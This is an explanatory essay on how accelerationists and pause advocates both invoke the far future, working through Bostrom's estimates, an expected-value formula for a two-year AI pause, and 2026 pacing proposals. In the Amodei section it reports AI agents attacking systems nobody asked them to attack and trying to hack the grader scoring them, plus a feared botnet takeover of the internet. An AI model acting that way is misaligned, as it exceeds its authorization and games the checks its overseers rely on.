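# Appeals to astronomical stakes for and against pausing AI

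## How the far future entered the debate about the pace of AI

An appeal to astronomical stakes is an argument based on the premise that the long-run future could hold so much value, over so many lives and so much time, that effects on it outweigh everything else. People on both sides of the dispute about the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) use this premise. Accelerationists think developers should build AI faster, or at least that nobody should slow them down. Pause advocates want to halt or delay the development of more capable AI, usually until its developers can show that it is safe.

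Suppose governments are considering a two-year international pause on training frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. An accelerationist objects that the pause would postpone a civilization of trillions upon trillions of people, and that the lives that would have filled those two years will never be lived. A pause advocate replies that none of those people will ever live if a badly built AI destroys humanity first, and that better odds are worth a two-year delay. Since they agree about how big the future is, that premise alone cannot settle whether to pause. The decision also depends on premises that usually get less attention, about how a pause would change the odds of a good future and how much value would be lost through the delay itself.

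Both speakers reason in terms of expected value, whether or not they use the phrase. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue attempt with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as a rescue that is certain to save 100. The method gives sensible answers in insurance and public health, but stranger ones when one of the outcomes is enormous. If an action could secure 10²³ lives (a one with 23 zeros), even a one-in-a-billion chance of success has an expected value of 10¹⁴ lives, more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive.

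The argument also depends on the term "existential risk". In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) describes it as a risk of an outcome that would either destroy the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction would count, as would a permanent worldwide tyranny, but a war that killed a billion people might not if the survivors could rebuild. The term has long been used outside philosophy. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which the AI company Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

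### From the cost of delay to the priority of safety

*Astronomical Waste* is a seven-page paper in moral philosophy about the settlement of space. Bostrom addresses it mainly to utilitarians, who think that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being. The paper makes no proposal about AI, but it already contains the outlines of both arguments about the two-year pause.

Bostrom begins with the energy that stars give off. An advanced civilization could use it to support people living good lives, and whatever nobody uses is gone for good. To quantify this, he first reports the astronomer Milan Ćirković's estimate that each century of delay means the loss of at least 10⁴⁶ potential human lives in our supercluster of galaxies. That figure assumes that a civilization could put everything now going to waste to productive use. No known technology comes close to this, and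 Bostrom thinks it is a poor assumption for an estimate meant as a lower bound.

So Bostrom counts again, starting from individual stars. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform perhaps 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could therefore run some 10²⁵ simulated minds at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay forgoes about 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom converts to about 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he gives a more cautious figure, which assumes that an average star could sustain ten billion biological humans. The supercluster then has room for 10²³ people, and each second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion lives. The two estimates differ by many orders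 of magnitude, but Bostrom's argument requires only that the number be huge.

Losing possible lives means losing value only on certain assumptions. The lives would have to be worth living, which Bostrom considers a safe assumption for any civilization able to settle the stars. Value must also add up across people, so that one person's happiness counts no less because many others are happy, and it must not count for less merely because it is far in the future. He says that a theory on which value adds up only in part, or which discounts the future slightly, can lead to much the same conclusion.

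On these premises, bringing settlement forward by a single second would add more than 10²⁹ lives, or ten trillion on the cautious estimate, and hardly anything else could do as much good. An accelerationist who read only this far would seem to have a utilitarian argument for building every useful technology as fast as possible.

Bostrom argues that it would be far worse for space settlement never to happen than for it to happen late. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what a catastrophe that prevented settlement would. He estimates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

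If the usable future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of getting it by one percentage point is worth about as much as one percent of its length, or ten million years. This holds whichever population estimate is right, because both sides of the comparison are shares of the same total. At this rate, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance by about two in a billion. But the result depends heavily on the assumed length of the future. Someone who expects a good future to last only ten thousand years should accept at most a century of delay for one percentage point.

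Bostrom concludes that for utilitarians reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". By safety he means the probability that settlement eventually happens, which a slower pace might raise, lower or leave unchanged. *Astronomical Waste* offers no way to tell which holds for a given technology, so its conclusion does not by itself favor a pause. If a pause made a good future even slightly less likely, Bostrom's reasoning would count heavily against it. An accelerationist who believes that pausing adds to the danger can therefore accept the paper's argument and still oppose the two-year pause.

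The priority of safety also depends on giving full weight to people who do not yet exist. Bostrom considers a person-affecting view, which counts benefits and harms to existing people but gives no weight to bringing new people into existence. On this view, human extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each of about six billion lives (the population when he wrote). That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, but it would not dwarf all other concerns. Speed becomes more important, because some people now alive might survive to live vastly longer and better lives if the technology arrived in time. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%. Someone with a person-affecting view therefore has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, whereas a utilitarian should always choose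 safety over speed. Bostrom worked out this trade-off for advanced AI in a 2026 paper on timing.

### The two camps

Of the several accelerationist movements, effective accelerationism, or e/acc, invokes the cosmos most openly. Some of its founders set out their thinking in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy, that life and intelligence are products of this tendency, and that capitalism is a further form of intelligence that continues it. The movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations, which need not be human. They write that for intelligence to reach the stars, "the light of consciousness/intelligence will have to be transduced to non-biological ...", and they rank work that hastens this among the best ways to help civilization grow. They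 answer people who want to slow down by arguing that holding civilization in a static equilibrium invites catastrophe and throws away huge benefits.

The e/acc argument differs somewhat from the case for speed in *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom counts worthwhile lives, while the founders of e/acc care about the growth of intelligence and the energy at its command, and profess no particular loyalty to biological life. Their step from physics to ethics is weak. In a comment under the text, one reader imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. The comparison is rude but fair, because physics may favor an outcome without making it good. An accelerationist can make an argument that is harder to dismiss by dropping the thermodynamics and saying only that future minds would be valuable and that delay means fewer of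 them.

On the other side, the appeal comes mostly from longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. The writer Gwern Branwen argues that "human extinction represents the loss of literally astronomical amounts of utility." He is quoted in *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The entry notes that Bostrom used "astronomical waste" for the value lost when a vast future arrives late, while Branwen and several others use it for the value lost when that future never arrives. Branwen's sentence makes no claim about pausing AI. A pause advocate who borrows it must add that AI could cause extinction and that a pause would make this less likely, and an informed opponent will challenge the second claim.

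*‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a Truthdig article critical of both e/acc and effective altruism, places the two movements very close together. It argues that they differ most over how dangerous artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) would be, with accelerationists putting the existential risk very low or at zero. The article perhaps understates how much the two differ over what makes a future good, since e/acc's founders care little whether humans take part in it. Still, if the main disagreement is about the level of risk, agreeing on the value of the future will not resolve it.

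Many people in both camps never appeal to astronomical stakes. An accelerationist may care about cures for diseases, economic growth or keeping ahead of China, and a pause advocate may be thinking of the people alive today. Not all longtermists want a pause, and some expect that one would backfire.

### What people are proposing in late 2026

The most sweeping demand comes from PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems until developers can show that they are safe. The two-year pause is a milder proposal with an end date. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated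 AI development. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a letter hosted on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

The same month brought a fuller proposal from the chief executive of Anthropic. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. Since roughly the summer, he writes, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. An incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face had also alarmed him. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the "grader"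 that evaluated their performance. They did little damage. Amodei's fear is that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
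2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this face legal obstacles and would need government support.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

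Amodei says that training and technical progress would continue under pacing, but companies would take the time they need to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He thinks that the calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He considers today's models very useful for such research, and thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. That is about the length of the pause in the example, although Amodei would use the time differently. He also acknowledges that delay can do harm, since his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later.

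Rivals soon backed him. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call for a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) lists leaders from Google among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown.

President Donald Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. At his golf resort in Ireland he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and he called the dire warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On September 14 he added that all the United States needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Garekar attributes his refusal to competition with China, in which Trump thinks regulation could forfeit leadership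 in AI. This argument for acceleration does not appeal to the far future. Trump and his allies also dismiss the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving. The charge of self-interest has some merit, since Amodei himself presents coordinated pacing as a way for the leading developers to do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, but that does not make the warnings wrong.

Two weeks later, on September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and leaves the companies to police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as settled. The White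 House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Amodei (2026) followed on November 30 with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five principles for legislation: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. This time he explicitly set himself apart from pause advocates. He writes that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, because its benefits are great, and because he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise. He also objects to thinking of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the chance depends on how people build the technology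 and how societies govern it. Pause advocates could agree, and would add that a halt is one of the choices that improve the odds.

As of early December 2026, the proposal has not become law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American legislation on AI has largely stalled, though the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders want a bill. They may face resistance from the White House. Terry (2026) judges in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas have so far had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

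## Writing out both arguments on the same terms

A two-year pause could change the value of the future in three ways. It could make a good outcome more or less likely, it would make everything good start later, and it would deprive people alive now of some benefits while they waited. According to an EA Forum entry on speeding up development, the philosopher Nick Beckstead divides efforts to improve the world in much the same way. He separates "trajectory changes", which include reducing existential risk, from speeding up development and from "proximate benefits", the fairly predictable good that someone does by curing a child's blindness or saving a life. Accelerationists tend to emphasize lost time and lost cures, while pause advocates tend to emphasize the trajectory. Comparing their arguments requires adding up all three effects in the same unit and over the same period.

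### The equation

The first case is a world without a pause. Let V be the value of the long-run future if it goes well, counted in lives, and let s be the probability that it goes well. If we assume for now that a future that goes badly is worth nothing, the expected value of the future is sV.

The pause brings in three more quantities. Δ, the Greek capital delta, is the change in the odds, the amount by which a pause raises s, or lowers it if Δ is negative. The delay loss, d, is the fraction of V that disappears because everything good starts later. C is the present cost, what a pause costs people alive now, for example because medical advances reach them too late. With a pause, the future has a probability of s + Δ of going well and is worth (1 − d)V if it does. After subtracting the present cost, its expected value is

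(s + Δ)(1 − d)V − C

Taking away the sV that the world could expect without a pause leaves the net value of pausing:

(s + Δ)(1 − d)V − sV − C

Multiplying out the brackets gives V(Δ − s·d − Δ·d) − C. Since Δ and d are both small, their product is too small to matter, and dropping it leaves a formula that fits on one line:

V(Δ − s·d) − C

A positive result favors the pause. The bracket contains the change in the odds and the loss from starting late. That loss is multiplied by s because a future that was going to fail anyway loses nothing by starting late. Both terms in the bracket are shares of V, so the amounts they represent grow with V, while C stays the same however large the future is.

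### Numbers for a two-year pause

The figures that follow are illustrative. Some have a source, and others, Δ above all, are there only to show how the formula behaves.

A deliberately low figure is enough for V. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom leaves out space settlement and simulated minds and asks how many people could live on Earth. He adopts the philosopher Derek Parfit's assumption that the planet will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and he supposes that it could sustain a billion people at a time. If each person lives about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion. The same paper gives 10⁵² lives as a lower bound for a future of simulated minds. Anyone who expects humanity to settle other star systems will find 10¹⁶ far too small, but it doesn't depend on any technology that does not yet exist.

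Setting s at 0.8 means a one-in-five chance that the long-run future goes badly if nobody pauses. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had looked into the question, though he warned that they rest heavily on subjective judgment. The exact value matters little here because s only scales the delay loss in the formula.

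The figure for d comes from a 2013 blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, also called *Astronomical waste*. As the EA Forum entry on the subject explains, the universe has existed for roughly ten billion years. If natural processes were destroying a large share of its usable resources every year, little would remain by now, so even before looking at the evidence one should expect a loss of no more than about one part in ten billion a year. The universe does seem to be expanding and burning down slowly enough to fit that rate. A two-year delay would then lose two parts in ten billion of V (2 × 10⁻¹⁰).

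This is a rough upper bound, and it counts only natural losses. It also suits a future among the stars better than the Earth-bound future assumed in V = 10¹⁶. If Earth becomes uninhabitable on a fixed date a billion years from now, losing two years means losing two parts in a billion, which is ten times as much, though even that is too high because people would go on living on Earth during the pause. The example keeps Christiano's figure, and a tenfold error in d would not change any of the results for a Δ of one percentage point.

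C should represent the case for speed fairly. About 62 million people die each year, or 124 million in two years. Setting C at 124 million assumes that AI would end death from every cause and that the pause would delay this by the full two years. Some accelerationists claim nearly this much. Barnett (2026) writes in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that a decade of delay would mean nearly a billion deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented. At that rate, C would be nearer 200 million. The AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that if anyone builds artificial general intelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies in his 2026 paper on timing that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

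The example uses two values for the remaining term, Δ. In one, a pause raises the chance of a good future by one percentage point, and in the other it lowers it by one. Both calculations are then repeated with a future a million times larger. All results are in expected lives.

| V | Δ | Change in the odds (V·Δ) | Delay loss (V·s·d) | Present cost (C) | Net value of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
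| 10¹⁶ | +0.01 | +100 trillion | −1.6 million | −124 million | about +100 trillion |
| 10¹⁶ | −0.01 | −100 trillion | −1.6 million | −124 million | about −100 trillion |
| 10²² | +0.01 | +10²⁰ | −1.6 trillion | −124 million | about +10²⁰ |
| 10²² | −0.01 | −10²⁰ | −1.6 trillion | −124 million | about −10²⁰ |

### What the size of the future does to the answer

With the smaller V and a positive Δ, the pause comes out ahead by 99.9999 trillion lives. The delay loss and the present cost together subtract about 126 million lives, more than the population of most countries, but this barely changes the total. If Δ is negative, the pause loses by a slightly larger margin. Multiplying V by a million multiplies the gain or loss by a million without changing its sign.

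The larger V does make C look even smaller. At 10¹⁶ lives, C is about one part in 800,000 of the expected lives at stake in the change in the odds, and at 10²² it is about one part in 800 billion. The case for speed would gain little from arguing that people saved from death could live for a thousand years and should each count ten times. C would rise to 1.24 billion, which is still tiny beside the 100 trillion at stake when V is 10¹⁶.

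Barnett, writing as MatthewJBar, objects that more than 10²³ potential people "will always swamp anything on the other side of the equation", making billions of real people negligible. His arithmetic is correct, and he takes it as a reason to reject the moral framework that produces it. But the swamping does not by itself favor a pause. In the second and fourth rows of the table, the same V swamps the same C, and the pause is a disaster.

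The pause breaks even when Δ equals s·d + C/V. For V = 10¹⁶, that is about 1.26 × 10⁻⁸, or one chance in 80 million. For V = 10²², it is about one in six billion, nearly all of it from the delay loss, because C/V is negligible. The size of V decides the matter only in the narrow range between those two values. For example, a pause that improved the odds by one in a billion would lose if V were 10¹⁶, because the deaths of 124 million people would outweigh ten million expected lives, but it would win if V were 10²². Nobody can estimate a treaty's effect on the fate of civilization to nine decimal places, however. A case for a pause that needed a Δ of that size would rest on a minute probability multiplied by a huge number, and whether such reasoning deserves any trust is a separate question.

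For a Δ anywhere near one percentage point, V sets how much is at stake and Δ sets which way the answer goes.

### What each side has to argue

These results weaken the accelerationist argument that appeals only to delayed expansion. A two-year pause loses the same small share of V however large V is. The expected loss is 1.6 million lives on the smaller V and 1.6 trillion on the larger. The second figure sounds like a devastating objection to a pause, but on the larger V, one percentage point of the probability of reaching that future is worth 10²⁰ lives. Bostrom's figure of more than 10²⁹ lives for each second of delay is also alarming, but it doesn't help us decide between speed and safety either.

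According to the EA Forum entry, leaving the universe's resources unused for ten years might lose a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade means an expected loss of a thousandth of that value, which is a million times as much.

An accelerationist who appeals to the far future therefore needs a claim about Δ, either that a pause would make a good future less likely or that it would have almost no effect on the odds. If V stays in the sum, that effect has to be extremely small, since a Δ of one in a million is still worth ten billion lives when V is 10¹⁶, about 80 times the present loss. Barnett makes a claim about Δ when he holds that delay would not meaningfully lower the risk of extinction, but he also denies that anyone can foresee effects over billions of years. Without that second premise, a small Δ would not be enough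 for his argument.

The pause advocate has the same obligation. A missing claim about Δ is easier to overlook on this side of the debate, because talk of extinction already sounds like talk of probability. But the danger of AI enters the formula through s, and a low s does not imply a positive Δ. Someone could put the chance of a good future at only 50 percent and still think a pause would lower it to 45 percent.

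The two appeals have the same form, and some versions of each are much stronger than others. An accelerationist who argues that a pause would lower the odds of a good future by a percentage point has exactly as much at stake as a pause advocate who argues that it would raise them by one. The appeal to lost time is far weaker than either. Pause advocates have no equally popular argument with the same defect, since they seldom appeal to the far future without mentioning catastrophe. This difference between the usual forms of the two arguments is not evidence about whether a pause would help.

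Bostrom's 2013 paper turns the priority of Δ into a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In the formula, this means considering only Δ. He doesn't treat the rule as absolute, since people have other moral ends besides preventing catastrophe. He also argues that saving a billion lives would almost certainly change the total amount of existential risk, for better or worse, by enough to outweigh the direct good of saving them. This should trouble anyone who relies on C alone. On his premises, even the cures that a pause would delay matter most for their effects on existential risk. A healthier and richer world might be more stable, or it might develop dangerous technologies sooner, and we can't tell which from the number of lives saved.

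### When V does not factor out

All of this assumes that a good future is worth the same amount, V, with or without a pause, and that a bad future is worth nothing. If either assumption fails, V is no longer a common factor in the formula.

A small difference in the quality of the future can outweigh a percentage point of probability. Suppose that governments could enforce a pause only by building a surveillance system that they never dismantled, and that it made every later life 2 percent less worth living. The pause still raises the odds from 0.80 to 0.81, but 0.81 × 0.98 is 0.7938, which is less than 0.80, so the world loses 62 trillion lives' worth of value in expectation. Suppose instead that a pause lowered the odds to 0.79 but gave countries time to agree on better laws for advanced AI, which made a good future 2 percent better. The pause then gains 58 trillion lives' worth of value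 in expectation.

Futures can differ in size as well. An accelerationist might believe that without a pause humanity would settle other stars and have 10²² lives ahead of it, and that a pause would confine it to Earth for good, with 10¹⁶. In that case size does determine which side the argument favors, and it would favor speed even if a pause made survival on Earth certain. The argument then depends on the premise that two years would have so drastic an effect, and that premise needs defending. A reader can keep the simpler formula by counting a future stuck on Earth as one that has gone badly, which is roughly what Bostrom does when he lists permanent stagnation among the existential catastrophes. The accelerationist's belief then becomes a claim that Δ is strongly negative.

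Bad futures may also have some worth. If they are worth B lives on average, the change in the odds contributes Δ(V − B) instead of ΔV, because moving probability from a bad future to a good one gains only the difference between them. If a future ruled by AI were worth nine tenths as much as a good human one, an improvement of one percentage point would be worth ten trillion lives instead of 100 trillion. Barnett argues that AI systems that destroyed humanity would go on to build their own civilization, which is in effect an argument for a large B. If bad futures were worse than nothing, for instance because of great suffering, B would be negative and changing the odds would matter even more.

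### Growth counted over decades, risk left uncounted

People rarely write out a sum like this in public arguments, and the most common mistake is to follow the effects on one side for much longer than those on the other. One example is a June 2026 online exchange between Barnett, the podcast host Rob Wiblin and Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy. They were discussing the economist Matt Clancy's estimate of how much slightly faster growth is worth. Much of what Wiblin posted was a chatbot's answer, so Clancy's article is a more reliable source for the figures.

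Clancy, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (2026), imagines that income per person in the United States grows by 2.1 percent for one year instead of the usual 2 percent, then returns to 2 percent. An extra 0.1 percent of about $90,000 is $90 per person, or $30.6 billion across 340 million Americans. The gain lasts because later growth builds on a slightly higher base. The average American is about 40 and might work for another 25 years, and $90 a year over that time comes to $765 billion for the whole population.

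American life expectancy has tended to rise by about 0.1 years annually. Clancy supposes that 5 percent faster progress would add 5 percent to that year's rise, an extra 0.005 years or 1.8 days per person. At $282,000 for a year of life, the low end of the US health department's range, this gain is worth $479 billion nationwide and brings the total to about $1.2 trillion. Clancy also built an online calculator, Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), which allows for later generations and discounts distant benefits. It models the economy over 300 years with and without the change, and his default settings give about the same answer.

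The estimate is crude, as Clancy says, but reasonable for showing how valuable a little broadly shared progress can be. The first year contributes $30.6 billion of the income gain, and most of the gain comes from the other 24 years. Clancy's article discusses neither a pause on AI nor the risk of extinction.

Krier (2026) connected Clancy's article to the debate over pausing AI. In a post that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced, he praised the article and wrote that talk of a pause made him think of the enormous cumulative value the world would lose, the poverty that would persist and the needless deaths from delayed medical advances. He allowed that there might be worlds in which some version of a pause was worth considering, but thought the evidentiary bar for delay should be "pretty high".

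Krier is right that the losses from a pause accumulate, and pause advocates often overlook this. But he counts decades of lost growth while putting no number on a catastrophe, and asks only that people who predict one bring strong evidence. The losses from a catastrophe would accumulate too. If everyone died, all later growth would be lost, including the extra $90 a year. A smaller problem is that Clancy's estimate may not carry over to a pause. Clancy compares his one-year boost to a runner who sprints briefly and then stays ahead at the old pace. A pause would have the opposite effect only if the lost ground were never made up, and AI development might well speed up for a while after a pause ended.

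Both sides can be put in Clancy's terms without bringing in the far future. If the 340 million Americans now alive have about 40 years left on average, their remaining lives are worth about $3.8 quadrillion at $282,000 a year. The $1.2 trillion from a year of slightly faster growth is about one three-thousandth of that. If the same boost raised the chance of everyone dying soon by more than about one in 3,000, living Americans would be better off without it. A pause could cost far more than $1.2 trillion. If it stopped all growth in incomes and life expectancy for two years, the loss would be about $50 trillion, 40 times Clancy's figure, and the pause would have to lower the risk of death for everyone by about 1.3 percentage points to make up for it. Stopping the training of frontier models would not halt all growth, but someone who expects AI to push growth far above 2 percent could reasonably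 put the loss higher. Over a span of decades, then, the present cost is serious, and lowering the risk by one percentage point might or might not be enough to justify a pause.

The other way to be consistent is to count far-future effects in both arguments. This may seem to give accelerationists an excellent argument. Two years without growth would leave the world about 4 percent poorer than it would otherwise have been, and if it stayed 4 percent poorer forever, d would be 0.04 instead of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. With s at 0.8, the delay would reduce the expected value of the future by 3.2 percent of V. That is more than the pause would gain by improving the odds by one percentage point, so the net loss would be over 200 trillion lives.

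But the gap cannot last forever, because growth must eventually slow almost to nothing. An economy that grew by 2 percent a year for 10,000 years would be about 10⁸⁶ times its present size, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A world that paused for two years would reach the same economic ceiling a little later. If the 4 percent gap persists for 10,000 years out of a billion, the loss is only four ten-millionths of V. That is far more than Christiano's figure for delay but still tiny compared with a percentage point. Clancy's calculation works well over 25 or 300 years, but it cannot simply be extended to a billion.

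In the essay he linked in the exchange, Barnett is more careful on this point than Krier is in his post, because he counts both the deaths from delay and the deaths from extinction, over the same lifetimes. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both judgments make sense if he counts only people now alive. Ten percentage points of eight billion lives is 800 million, against about 62 million deaths in a year. One percentage point is 80 million, against his own figure of nearly a billion deaths in a decade. That figure is open to dispute, since about 620 million people die in ten years at the present rate.

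He also points out that nearly all stories in which AI kills everyone assume it is extraordinarily capable. An AI able to devise the molecular machines that Yudkowsky fears might also be able to cure aging. A pause advocate who assumes such powers when estimating the danger therefore has to assume them when estimating C. Likewise, an accelerationist who expects AI to abolish death within a few years cannot consistently think it too weak to do much damage.

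### Signs of one-sided counting

Most one-sided arguments of this kind show one or more of the following signs, whichever camp they come from.

- The benefits and the harms have different end dates. A writer adds up lost growth for 25 years or 300 but treats a catastrophe as one bad event, or counts extinction in 10¹⁶ lives and the cost of a pause as two years of lost sales.
- People not yet born appear on only one side. An accelerationist may mourn the trillions who will never live because expansion started late, and then describe extinction as the death of eight billion.
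- One side gets a figure and the other gets an adjective. "A trillion dollars" against "speculative risks" is an example, and so is "the loss of all future generations" against "some delay to medical progress". A missing number has in practice been set at zero.
- The argument takes success for granted. To say that each year of delay forfeits a given number of future lives is to set s at 1, as if a good future were waiting at the end of the road and only the date were in doubt. Some pause advocates do the reverse, treating disaster as certain without a pause and safety as certain with one.
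- AI is all-powerful in the paragraph about its dangers and ordinary in the paragraph about its benefits, or the other way round.
- The writer spends pages on how many stars there are and never estimates, even roughly, what two years without training frontier models would do to the odds.

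## Finding which way a pause would change the long-run future

In the example, a two-year pause gains about 100 trillion expected lives if it raises the chance of a good future by one percentage point, and loses about as many if it lowers it by the same amount. Nobody can measure Δ directly, so people argue about narrower questions, such as whether safety researchers would learn anything useful during a pause, or whether governments would ever lift it. They also disagree about V, including whether a future run by AI would be a loss and whether a vast future would be good at all.

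### Progress and the date of the end

Opponents of a pause usually assume that reaching the future sooner is better. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this depends on what eventually ends humanity. He imagines a burst of progress that puts science, wealth, institutions and moral norms one year ahead of where they would have been. If humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because the Sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final quality, which could be much higher. But if progress itself causes the end, for instance through a technology that inevitably destroys its inventors, the end also comes a year sooner and nothing replaces the skipped year.

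A simple example shows the difference. Suppose humanity has five years left, and quality of life rises by one point a year, from 1 to 5.

| | Fixed end date | End moves with progress |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1+2+3+4+5 = 15 | 1+2+3+4+5 = 15 |
| Everything a year earlier | 2+3+4+5+6 = 20 | 2+3+4+5 = 14 |
| Everything a year later | 1+1+2+3+4 = 11 | 1+1+2+3+4+5 = 16 |

Ord takes no position on which kind of end is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress. He objects that the usual case for progress leaves this question out. Historians can show that technology has made lives longer and richer, but that evidence cannot show whether technology will also make the end come sooner.

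Speeding up progress can still have the higher expected value when a fixed end is unlikely. In the toy history, the extra year is worth six times the skipped one, so hurrying is better in expectation if the chance of a fixed end is above one in six. In Ord's example, final years are ten times as good as present ones and the threshold is 10 percent. He thinks this is a promising way to rescue the argument. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* similarly argues that civilizations that destroy themselves have probably spread less widely, governed themselves worse and ended earlier than the rest, so most of the value lies in worlds with a fixed end. The essay concedes that this reasoning can fail. Slowing down would be better if self-inflicted ends were 15 times as likely as fixed ones and fixed-end worlds were only ten times as valuable.

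For the two-year pause, Ord's argument mainly affects the delay loss, d. If delaying progress also delays humanity's end, d is negative, because the pause gives eight billion people two more years, or about 160 million century-long lives. That is slightly more than the present cost, C, but tiny compared with the 100 trillion lives that one percentage point is worth.

Whether a delay changes the odds depends on whether the risk is a transition risk or a state risk, a distinction Ord takes from Bostrom. A transition risk comes from taking a particular step, such as building the first AI that could overpower humanity. Waiting two years only postpones this risk unless people use the time to prepare. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having countries point nuclear weapons at each other. If advanced AI would end such a condition, every year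 of delay adds to the danger. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* summarizes a related argument by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner that faster growth shortens the time spent at each risky level of technology, and that richer societies may spend more on protecting themselves. The second effect helps only if their willingness to pay for safety rises faster than its cost.

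We can estimate the state risk roughly. Ord cites fossil evidence that natural extinction risk is below one in 1,000 per century. Two more years would add at most about 0.002 percentage points of risk, so asteroids and supervolcanoes give almost no reason to hurry. Human-made dangers could give a stronger reason. If dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics carried an existential risk of 0.1 percent a year, and advanced AI would end that risk, a two-year pause would lower the odds of a good future by about 0.16 points. To cancel a one-point gain from the pause, the yearly risk would have to be around 0.6 percent, which adds up to almost an even chance of catastrophe in a century. Few estimates are that high, and many that come close count AI among the main dangers.

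A pause on frontier models would also slow one technology while leaving most others alone, which Ord calls differential progress. He notes that if speeding up everything were bad but speeding up some parts were good, speeding up the rest would have to be worse than average. Pause advocates in effect put frontier AI among the parts that are worse to speed up. Barnett doubts that anyone can separate the dangerous part of AI from the useful one. He expects general-purpose AI agents to do far more for medicine than specialized biology tools, because cures depend on manufacturing, logistics and much else, and he thinks people worry about the agents because of that same generality. If he is right, a pause would give up large benefits in the present, but that does not make Δ negative.

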